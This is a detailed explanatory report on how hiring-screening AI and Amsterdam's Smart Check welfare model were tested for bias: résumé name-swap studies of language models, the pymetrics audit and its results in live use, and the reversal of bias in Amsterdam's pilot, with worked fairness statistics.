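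The direction of bias can change with the question, even for the same résumé. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, whether they would hire a candidate and, separately, what salary they would offer. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. But all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less on average, which a test that asked only about hiring would have missed. The pay gap was under three cents on the dollar across all industries, although it reached 11 cents for one model in consulting. For two models, the gap was about twice as large when the researchers signalled sex with pronouns instead of names.

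Comparing scores by race and by sex separately can hide differences between groups defined by both. In an experiment by An and colleagues, several leading models gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men. Webster cites this experiment, as do Kitahara and Yamaguchi.

### Real applicants and uninformative scores

A name swap isolates the effect of the name, but it can't show how a model would treat real applicants. Anzenberg and colleagues, who work for the hiring-software company Eightfold, scored about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024 after removing names and other personal details. They counted a candidate as selected if the score was at or above the model's median. The lowest impact ratio for race ranged from 0.64 to 0.81 across nine language models, compared with 0.96 for Eightfold's own product.

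These ratios are compatible with the name-swap results. GPT-4o's ratio of 0.77 compares Native American candidates, of whom it selected 59%, with Asian candidates, of whom it selected 77%. It selected 66% of Black candidates and 69% of white candidates, a ratio of 0.96. The real candidates also differed in experience, skills and the jobs they applied for, so the gaps could reflect bias, proxies for race or qualifications. Eightfold had an interest in the outcome, and its product had learned from hiring data, while the language models had no special training for the task. Its results are a reason to test a general-purpose model on real applications, but an independent tester should repeat the comparison.

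A model can also pass a bias test because it can't tell good candidates from bad ones. A model that gives everyone a 7 out of 10 has an impact ratio of 1 and no counterfactual gap, but it is useless for screening. Webster tested eight widely used AI platforms with résumés that didn't match the job and résumés stuffed with keywords. Several platforms that seemed relatively unbiased failed to distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. Webster therefore recommends testing competence alongside bias. A simple check is to include some clearly unqualified candidates in every name-swap test and see whether the model rejects them.

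### Dialect and age

In 2024 Hofmann and colleagues reported in the journal *Nature* that language models could avoid openly negative statements about Black people while judging speakers of African American English less favourably. They gave models texts in that dialect and in standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked them to judge the speakers. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, linked speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, they were also more likely to convict those speakers and to sentence them to death.

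Karvonen and Marks found bias in the opposite direction for names and colleges. Dialect is a less obvious sign of race than a name, and developers know that researchers test names. Training that discourages racist statements may not change how a model responds to dialect. Most résumés use standard English, so a name-swap test would rarely reveal dialect bias. This bias matters more for software that reads chat messages, answers to open questions or interview transcripts. A tester could check for it by having people who speak both the dialect and standard English write the same answers in each.

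Newer models can also respond to a person's background in tasks that few audits cover. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, had GPT-5.4 play characters with different races, gender identities and political views and choose between two reasonable actions in everyday situations. They found 506 situations in which the groups' choices differed significantly. For example, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal ways of communicating 40% of the time, compared with 57% for white, Black and Asian characters. The researchers were searching for such differences and could try up to four scenarios for each pairing of an activity with a characteristic, so the total is a poor measure of how common the differences are, and some are probably due to chance.

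Age has received less attention than race and gender in these tests. Yet Workday, whose screening software is common among large US companies, faces class-action claims alleging discrimination against older applicants as well as Black and female applicants. Gao and colleagues note that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the company must face these claims. An age test is harder to design than a name swap because names reveal little about age, and changing more revealing details, such as graduation dates and years of experience, may also change a person's qualifications.

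In 2025, Guilbeault and colleagues reported, also in *Nature*, that age and gender can interact. When ChatGPT wrote résumés for invented candidates, it made women younger and less experienced than men. When it evaluated résumés, it rated older men more highly. A test that compared applicants by age alone could miss this interaction.

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) included age in its test of a job-matching system based on embeddings. The researchers, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, used language models to write résumés for 100 invented candidates and then added signals of age, sex, place of residence, language or disability. For every signal, the changes in scores and in who stayed on the shortlist were within the limits the researchers had set. But measures of how far candidates moved in the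 ranking and of the ranking's quality both produced borderline results, one of which concerned the neutral résumés. The test didn't vary race, so it doesn't contradict Wilson and Caliskan.

### Bias scores in model reports

Employers who can't run their own tests may look at what the developer has published. A common test is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, or BBQ. According to QCRI's guide to the benchmark, *BBQ*, each question describes two people who differ in a protected attribute or another characteristic, such as social class. For example, a question might say that an older man and a younger man both applied to work in a phone shop, and ask which of them was bad with technology. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information. Another version adds a sentence that gives the answer, to check whether the model will accept one that goes against the stereotype.

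The standard score for the questions without enough information is

(1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of stereotyped answers − 1)

where the share covers only the answers that pick one of the two people. A score of 0 means no bias on average, and 1 means that the model always picks the stereotyped person. If a model correctly declines to choose in 990 of 1,000 questions and picks the stereotyped person in 8 of the other 10, its score is 0.01 × 0.6, or 0.006. The model looks almost perfectly fair, although its few guesses are heavily stereotyped. This makes BBQ a poor guide to hiring, where a model has to advance or reject each applicant and can't decline to choose.

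Anthropic still used BBQ in its September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The section on bias and integrity has two other parts, on political even-handedness and elections, and the table of contents lists no test of hiring decisions. Anthropic used the same three headings in a June 2026 report.

There is older evidence that tests like these don't predict bias in realistic use. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) compared seven models on gender stereotypes about jobs. Three of their tests were short and artificial. In one, the model read a sentence about a physician and a secretary and had to decide which one "he" or "she" referred to. The researchers then asked the same models to write bedtime stories about children who grow up to do a particular job, descriptions of imaginary product users, and reading exercises for people learning English.

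The model that was least biased on the artificial tests was also the least biased on the realistic tasks no more often than chance, or about one time in seven with seven models. Results for the three realistic tasks were also largely unrelated. A model that wrote balanced bedtime stories might still write stereotyped user profiles, so even a realistic test can mislead if its task differs from the model's intended use. These models are now old, and the tests covered only men and women in 40 occupations. But the later résumé tests show the same sensitivity to the task, and Lum and colleagues recommend designing a separate evaluation for each specific use. For an employer, that would mean testing with its own job adverts and instructions, and with the share of applicants it plans to interview.

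## pymetrics: hiring models tested before use and measured in use

None of the résumé experiments followed a model into live hiring, but for the hiring company pymetrics there is evidence from both before and after release. The company said it tested every model for adverse impact before release, and outside researchers who audited that process in 2020 passed it with qualifications. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined 4,197,168 real applications that pymetrics models had scored between December 2018 and December 2022. The pooled results passed the four-fifths rule, but about a tenth of the individual positions the researchers could check showed adverse impact against Black applicants.

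### A model for each employer

Employers that used pymetrics sent applicants to its website to play 12 or 16 short games. In one, players popped balloons, which was meant to measure their willingness to take risks. Other games measured traits such as processing speed, altruism and planning. The models used only data on how applicants played, not their names, résumés or demographic details.

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how pymetrics built a model for each client. The client chose employees who did well in the role, typically 50 to 100, and had them play the games. A pymetrics data scientist drew a comparison sample from the company's database of past players, then trained a model to tell the two groups apart. Applicants scored high if they played like the client's chosen employees, which served as a proxy for being able to do the job.

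Bommasani and colleagues counted scores of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 as recommendations. The models recommended 58.2% of applications on average. Each position drew about 2,400 applications, so recruiters were unlikely to look at those the model had rejected. According to General (2026), in *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds*, another company acquired pymetrics in August 2022, and Harver now owns it.

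### The vendor's test

Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on what it called a bias group, usually more than 10,000 past players who had reported their sex and race. The company included equal numbers from each racial group. It then divided the pass rate of the lowest-scoring group by that of the highest. Because this impact ratio depends on the cut-off, the company calculated it with the cut-off at the 50th percentile of scores and again at the 70th. It said it would not release a model with a ratio below 0.8 at either point. If the data scientist couldn't find a model that was both predictive and compliant, the company could ask the client to choose different employees to train the model on, or it could give up on the model.

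The company also published its testing code, audit-AI. *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019) describes the code as comparing scores by age, sex and ethnicity, but neither the audit nor the study by Bommasani and colleagues examined age.

After releasing a model, pymetrics said, it repeated the test each year on the people who had actually applied, and it replaced any model that failed. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the original audit report by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, reproduces the company's instructions for adverse impact testing, which were to analyse each combination of position and location separately and to leave out any group that made up less than 2% of the data.

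### The 2021 audit

Four researchers from Northeastern University carried out the audit in summer 2020 and published it in 2021 in a paper with four pymetrics employees as co-authors. The company funded the work through a grant to the university, paid in full before the auditors delivered their findings. The auditors could publish bad results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem, and they didn't reveal their tests in advance. These terms protected the findings reasonably well, but the auditors and the company had agreed beforehand on what the audit would cover.

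The auditors read the source code and found that it calculated the four-fifths rule correctly for both sexes and five racial or ethnic groups, and that the models did not use demographic data as inputs. They then tried to get a biased model past this test by feeding the system manipulated data about a client's employees. Every attempt failed, because the software either could not produce a model that passed or corrected the bias.

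The auditors found that the process was weaker where it depended on people, because the software did not stop a data scientist from uploading a model without testing it. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

The auditors also checked how pymetrics handled missing data. Some groups had more missing results than others, and pymetrics filled the gaps with the median for all players, which might suit one group better than another. When the auditors tried other ways of filling the gaps on one model, its impact ratio hardly changed.

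That model came from the only client project for which the auditors had full data. They also saw the code from six other completed projects, one of them heavily customized. The audit is therefore good evidence about how the standard process worked, but much weaker evidence about the hundreds of models it produced.

By agreement, the auditors did not question the choice of the four-fifths rule and did not test combined groups such as Black women. They did not examine whether the games predicted job performance or whether the yearly retests worked. They also excluded any process customized for a client, which matters because a client could ask pymetrics to change the groups it tested or replace the four-fifths rule with another standard.

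Wilson and colleagues also could not directly audit whether the bias group resembled the people who would apply for a given job. The group contained only players who had applied to earlier clients and had chosen to answer the demographic survey. The company supplied some reassuring figures, including a list of players' countries and an internal study of who answered the survey. The auditors thought the yearly retests were a reasonable way to catch any remaining problem, but the audit did not cover them.

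The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to these limits. The original report adds that the process produces models that conform to the four-fifths rule for sex and race. The auditors had evidence for that only on the company's reference data, since they never measured a model on the job's actual applicants. A client could easily have missed this distinction. Bana, a researcher on the 2026 study, said in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that buyers tend to take an audit at face value.

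### Pooled results and results by position

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records on 3,372,132 applicants to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under their agreement, pymetrics could review the paper for confidential information but could not block or change it. The table gives their results for the four largest racial groups. The three columns on the right use a correction for multiple testing.

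| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions checked | Adverse impact, no correction | Adverse impact, corrected | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | Lost recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% | 11,513 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% | 29,320 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% | 647 |
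| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% | 1,519 |

The pooled impact ratio is 52.5 ÷ 58.3, or 0.90, for Black applicants and 0.91 for Asian applicants. Both comfortably pass the four-fifths rule, as they did in an earlier analysis by the company's own researchers. Yet more than a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to positions that showed adverse impact against them.

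An invented example shows how this can happen. A vendor screens for a warehouse job and a finance job, and 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply.

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 420 of 700 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Finance | 120 of 300 (40%) | 420 of 700 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Both | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 0.90 |

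The finance model clearly fails the four-fifths rule, but the pooled ratio passes because most of the Black applicants applied for the warehouse job, where there was no gap. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a different case, in which a tool favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavours them for finance jobs, so the two gaps cancel out. Some cancellation may have happened at pymetrics, but only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants, compared with 82 against Black applicants, so dilution probably explains more of the difference.

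Pooling can also show a disparity that neither model has on its own. Suppose the model for one job accepts 80% of every group and the model for another accepts 40%. If most white applicants choose the first job and most Black applicants the second, the pooled rates will differ even though neither model treats the groups differently. US guidelines call for checking adverse impact job by job, which avoids both problems, but the rules for New York City's bias audit law let vendors pool data from several employers.

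The lost recommendations in the table estimate how many more of a group's applications would have succeeded if, at each position with adverse impact, the group had been recommended at the same rate as the most-recommended racial group. Dividing them by the group's applications to those positions gives the average gap, which is 11,513 ÷ 39,986, or about 29 percentage points, for Black applicants and 29,320 ÷ 115,317, or about 25 points, for Asian applicants. The pooled gaps with white applicants were only five or six points. The estimate is probably a little high, because the highest rate at a position was sometimes partly due to chance.

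Groups defined by both race and gender often did worse than groups defined by one alone. About 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. Some of the difference comes from the method, because splitting applicants into more groups tends to raise the highest selection rate, which lowers every other group's ratio to it.

These figures cover a minority of applicants, because about 60% had no race on record. The company had told its auditors that over 75% of players filled in the demographic survey. The difference may be because employers could decide whether pymetrics was allowed to ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect that full data would reveal more affected applicants and positions. The totals would probably rise, but the percentages could move either way if employers that collected the information differed from those that did not. The 10.62%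 is also a share of only the 772 positions with enough data, and the results for the other positions are unknown.

### Telling a gap from chance

Besides an impact ratio below 0.8, the researchers required each gap to be statistically significant. They used a z-test, which divides the gap by the amount of random variation to be expected in it:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. A z of 1.96 or more is significant at the 5% level. In the finance job above, the gap is 0.20, p is 0.54 and z is 5.8, so chance is not a plausible explanation. With a tenth as many applicants and the same selection rates, z would be 1.8 and the position would not count, even though its impact ratio would still be 0.67.

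Repeating the test hundreds of times creates a different problem. Among 1,000 positions with no real gap, about 50 would look significant at the 5% level. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms to at most 5% of the gaps it flags, on average. It ranks the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

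p-value ≤ 0.05 × rank ÷ m

That test and all those with smaller p-values count as significant. If five positions have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three count. Without a correction, the fourth would count too. Under the stricter Bonferroni correction, only the first would count.

The correction cut the number of positions with adverse impact from 136 to 82 for Black applicants and from 46 to 6 for Hispanic applicants. The evidence of widespread adverse impact is therefore much stronger for Black and Asian applicants than for Hispanic applicants. The corrected count is better for judging the vendor as a whole, but the researchers point out that a regulator may investigate a single employer. An employer with one position and one significant gap has little reason to discount that gap because the vendor has hundreds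 of other clients.

### Why tested models showed gaps in use

General attributes the earlier failure to detect these disparities to audits that combined all the positions. That explanation applies to the company's published analysis of its results, but the 2021 audit missed the disparities because it didn't cover results in use.

It is harder to explain how a model could pass before release and fail afterwards. The 2026 study establishes that the gaps existed and that the models used only gameplay data, so racial groups must have played differently in ways that affected their scores. It does not establish why. Bana told Smith that there was no causal evidence, but she guessed that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. She also suspected that clients' existing employees, whom the models were trained to identify, were not very diverse, but the researchers had no data on this.

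Both ideas are plausible, but neither explains why the test before release did not detect the problem. That test compared outcomes, so it could detect a harmful proxy even if no one had identified it. Either something changed between testing and use in hiring, or some models never passed the test.

One possible explanation is distribution shift, which Amsterdam also encountered when it piloted its welfare software. The bias group was a broad mixture of past players, whereas a job in investment banking attracts a particular kind of applicant. The data covered 555 models and 1,746 positions, or about three positions per model on average. Passing one test could not guarantee the same result with three sets of applicants. Geography may also have mattered. Of the applicants who gave a country, about a third were in the United States. If most of the white applicants for a position lived in London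 and most of the Asian applicants in India, a gap between them might partly reflect differences between the two places.

The company may also have skipped the standard test for some models or used a different one. Clients could customize the test, US law did not cover some positions, and the records start more than a year before the audit. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how the company had developed its models, so they could not check whether each model with adverse impact had passed.

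A third possibility is that the test results looked too good because the data scientist used the bias group both to choose among models and to test the chosen one. This effect was probably small. With 2,000 players in each of five racial groups and half of them passing, the random error in an impact ratio is only about 0.03, or 3 points, far too little to explain gaps of 25 to 29 points.

pymetrics could narrow down the answer by taking each model that showed adverse impact with real applicants and testing it again on its original bias group. A pass would suggest a shift in who was applying, while a failure would mean the model should never have been released. This looks feasible for most of the models, since the company reran 495 of them for another part of the study.

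The yearly retests should have found many of these gaps, because they used real applicants and the company's instructions called for testing by position. It is unknown whether they found them, or how long a failing model stayed in use.

### Whether the testing helped

All the applications in the data went through the same vendor, and there is no comparison group of similar, untested models, so the data don't show whether the disparities would have been worse without the testing. The Stanford HAI summary's claim that these tools "increase racial bias" goes further than the evidence, because the study did not measure what the same employers would have done without them.

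Bommasani and colleagues cite the only outside benchmark, an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies and found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. That 7% measures something different from the 10.62% for pymetrics, because the experiment compared equally qualified applicants, whereas the pymetrics figures compare real applicants who may have differed in many ways.

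The results for sex are weak evidence that testing had some effect. Wilson and colleagues found that men and women differed significantly on between 30% and 47% of the gameplay measures, depending on the statistical test. Models built on those measures could easily have produced large gaps, but in use only 17 positions (1.75%) showed adverse impact against women and one against men. Testing may have weeded out the models that would have disadvantaged women, or the differences may have been too small to matter, since a large sample can make a trivial difference statistically significant.

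A recommendation was not a job offer, and the researchers didn't know how hiring managers used the scores. Some clients divided the scores into three or five bands instead of two. Managers could have reduced the disparity by interviewing people from every band or increased it by preferring the top band. The researchers also had no independent measure of who would have done the job well. An employer might defend a model by showing that its scores correlate with job outcomes such as sales. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) describes this as one of three kinds of evidence that the EEOC accepts. The study therefore gives regulators grounds to investigate these positions but does not show that any employer broke the law.

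Bana suggests that employers let a random sample of applicants past the software and track how they perform. If people the model would have rejected perform as well as those it recommended, the software is turning away good candidates, possibly more from one group than another.

### Rejection by every employer

Testing one model at a time also misses the effects on people who apply to several employers that use the same vendor. Pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer. Applicants whose style of play earned a bad score from one model often got a bad score from the next.

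Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. The figure would have been about 3% if each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the average in the data. Among those who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, but that is only about 20 of 522 people. In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, where the employers did not all use the same vendor, the number of applicants rejected everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce.

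Some of the repeated rejection may have been justified, because a weak candidate can expect several employers to say no, and the researchers could not measure how good anyone was. But when they had pymetrics score 939 randomly chosen applicants with 495 of its models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. People applying for the kinds of job they would realistically seek still needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

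## Amsterdam's welfare check: a bias that reversed in the pilot

Amsterdam's Smart Check model flagged welfare applications for investigation. The city's records cover the model from its first bias test to a live pilot in 2023, so they show when a model that had passed its test began to treat groups differently. The pymetrics records can't show this because they begin after release. The first version of Smart Check wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants. The city retrained it, and in testing the gap nearly disappeared. In the pilot, the new version wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often, and the city cancelled the project.

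Outsiders could check much of this. European privacy law kept the city from sharing applicants' data, so journalists wrote their own tests, city staff ran them on the real records, and the journalists got back the totals, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. This required some trust in the city. It also had a technical weakness, as Lighthouse Reports acknowledges in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. When the city reran its analysis, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some results for the retrained model differed from its earlier bias report by more than rounding would explain, though they were in the same direction.

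### What the model was for

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from a city policy advisor in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of its investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

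According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), officials also hoped to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much in benefits has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. It had reason to be careful, because over six years the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child care benefit fraud, based partly on an algorithm's risk profiles. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021.

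The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up contributions from the inputs so staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 inputs, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes and other likely proxies. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, each labeled as worth investigating or not. City officials admitted that this label was open to interpretation. The data also included only people whom someone had already decided to investigate. More than half were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

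### One model, four answers

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality about 30% more often than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

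The city measured its caseworkers the same way, which few agencies do before adopting software. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than others. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the process it was supposed to improve.

Whether the model looked biased against migrants depended on the metric. Lighthouse Reports calculated four for the original version.

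| Metric | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (share flagged) | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Three of the four measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants. The fourth, the false discovery rate, is worse for Dutch applicants, because investigators following up a flag on a Dutch applicant would more often have found nothing.

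The model would flag 346 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, including 137 who had done nothing that needed investigating. For non-Dutch applicants, it would flag 530 of every 1,000, including 177 who had done nothing that needed investigating. Dividing the share of each group that was wrongly flagged by that group's false positive rate shows that 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, so the base rates were 47% and 60%. Rates that high suggest that the table describes people from past investigations, not a normal stream of applications.

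### Why the city chose false positive share

The city decided to equalize the false positive share, so that the same proportion of each group would be investigated for no reason. Officials had considered how an unfounded investigation affects someone who needs the money, and they wanted to spread that burden evenly. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the efficiency of the model's predictions and neglected the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

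This fits the principle that false positives are the most serious errors in a punitive system. But the metric divides by everyone in the group, including people whose applications did need investigating, so it doesn't measure an honest applicant's risk of being flagged. If the city had lowered the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to 13.7%, equal to the Dutch share, with the same base rates, the model would have met the city's standard. But because honest applicants make up only 40% of the non-Dutch group, they would still have faced a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for honest Dutch applicants.

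### How reweighting worked

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse.

A common formula for such weights divides the number of cases expected if nationality and the label were unrelated by the actual number. Here is an invented set of 1,000 past investigations, half of them involving people with a Western nationality.

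| Nationality and label | Cases | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Western, not worthy | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |

Before weighting, 40% of the Western cases and 60% of the non-Western ones are investigation-worthy. Afterwards, both figures are 50%. Nationality is not an input to the model, but the model can learn from inputs that vary with it, such as a history of several addresses. Once the weighted groups have equal base rates, those inputs are less useful to the model as warning signs. This helps if caseworkers had labelled migrants unfairly, but if the difference in base rates was real, the weights also remove some useful information.

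In testing, the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal. The city had corrected only for nationality, so men remained more likely than women to face an unfounded investigation. The gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than everyone else, and that gap also grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports calls trade-offs between metrics mathematically guaranteed, but the theorems discussed with COMPAS don't go that far, because they allow several gaps to narrow together.

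Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned that reweighting by nationality would not guarantee fairness for combined groups, such as migrant women. Lighthouse later found the parenthood gap, and a city spokesperson confirmed that the city's bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

Internal tests showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers, and the city was confident enough to proceed. In *Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the Algorithm Register, the city wrote that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and was better than staff at judging which applications to investigate. The entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still includes both claims and doesn't mention the pilot's results.

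### The pilot

The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the city's register. Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

The system wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants. It also failed at its main purpose, since the number of investigations rose and investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem than when caseworkers did the screening.

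Accounts differ on what caseworkers did during the pilot. According to the Pulitzer Center story, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, any comparison with caseworkers relies on data from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

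The alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, told the council in late November 2023 that he had stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. He said the problem was that the city could not say definitely that the model didn't discriminate, a weaker claim than Groot Wassink's.

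### Whether the reversal could be chance

Judging by the pilot's size alone, De Koning's version is easier to defend. The 22% difference between men and women could be chance if the model wrongly flagged people fairly rarely, but probably wasn't if it did so often. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 16% of the time. If the figures were 20% and 24.4%, it would do so only about 3% of the time.

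At the lower rates, a tester would need roughly 3,200 men and 3,200 women to have an 80% chance of detecting such a gap. Reaching those numbers at the pilot's pace would have taken about a year, the period de Koning asked for.

Chance could have made several groups change places at once, because the groups overlap. If non-Dutch applicants were more often men, for example, a random excess of unfounded flags on Dutch applicants would also have raised the figure for women. Lighthouse examined eight groupings, three of them different age cut-offs, and with that many comparisons, one or two gaps would be unsurprising even in a fair model.

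Investigations rose because the model's scores were too high for ordinary applicants, which is a better explanation than chance. The scores were too high because more than half of the cases in the training data were investigation-worthy. If half of the training cases had that label, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. If only 20% of live applications deserved investigation, the odds before looking at an applicant's details would be 0.25 instead of 1. The same applicant's true odds would then be about 0.32, or a probability of 24%. To flag only people with a true probability above 56%, the city would have had to raise the cut-off to about 0.84.

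Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the cut-off was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. Raising it would have reduced unfounded flags in every group, but not necessarily by the same proportion, so the city would have had to measure the bias again.

### Which fairness results carry over

The same change in base rates can alter a fairness result even if the model works exactly as it did in testing. If people with a given outcome still look the same to the model, as Asiaee and Aryan assumed in the work discussed with COMPAS, a group's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) do not change. The other metrics follow from these rates and the group's base rate, p:

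selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

false positive share = (1 − p) × FPR

false discovery rate = false positive share ÷ selection rate

The table shows the results of these formulas for the original version of Smart Check. The last two columns give the results if its error rates stayed the same and 20% of each group needed investigating.

| | Dutch, as tested | Non-Dutch, as tested | Dutch, base rate 20% | Non-Dutch, base rate 20% |
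|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 47% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 44.4% | 59.2% | 44.4% | 59.2% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% | 29.6% | 46.9% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | 20.7% | 35.1% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | 70.0% | 74.8% |

The gap in the city's chosen metric grows from 4 percentage points to 14, although the model has not changed. In the test data, relatively few non-Dutch applicants had done nothing wrong, which kept their false positive share down despite a high false positive rate. When more of them have done nothing wrong, that rate applies to more people. The false discovery rate, which was higher for Dutch applicants, becomes higher for non-Dutch applicants.

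Equalized odds would have carried over, if the model had met it in the first place. By contrast, Asiaee and Aryan prove that a model can meet demographic parity under two different sets of base rates in only two situations. Either it is useless, flagging people with and without the outcome equally often, or the base rates change in exactly the right proportion. For two groups, A and B, the condition is

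change in p(A) × [TPR(A) − FPR(A)] = change in p(B) × [TPR(B) − FPR(B)]

and a developer has no reason to expect that of the real world.

Changing base rates could therefore have undone the city's correction, but they are unlikely to explain why the bias reversed. If the city had equalized the false positive shares on data with the base rates in the table, the false positive rate would have been about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch applicants, because a smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants were honest. Dutch applicants would then have come out worse in the pilot only if the share of honest people was at least 1.3 times as high among them as among the others. Even if every Dutch applicant was honest, more than 24% of the non-Dutch applicants would have needed investigating, which is hard to believe given that the city's caseworkers flagged about 7% of people.

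Something else probably also changed between testing and the pilot. The honest applicants in the training data were people a caseworker had found suspicious enough to investigate. Most honest applicants are very different from them, so the assumption behind the formulas and the error rates from testing were doubtful from the start. Investigators may also have judged cases differently in the pilot. The pilot's bias was against women and Dutch applicants, as the caseworkers' own bias had been. This might reflect something about Amsterdam's applicants or how its staff decide which cases to investigate, but no one has tested either idea.

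When the assumption does hold, a developer can detect changing base rates before any investigation is complete. Rearranging the first formula gives

p = (selection rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

If the original model flagged 29.6% of new Dutch applicants, their estimated base rate would be (29.6 − 25.9) ÷ (44.4 − 25.9), or 20%. Asiaee and Aryan use such estimates to reset each group's cut-off for demographic parity without waiting for new labels. The formula can also show that the assumption is wrong. If the model flagged only 15% of Dutch applicants, the estimate would be negative, so something other than the base rate must have changed.

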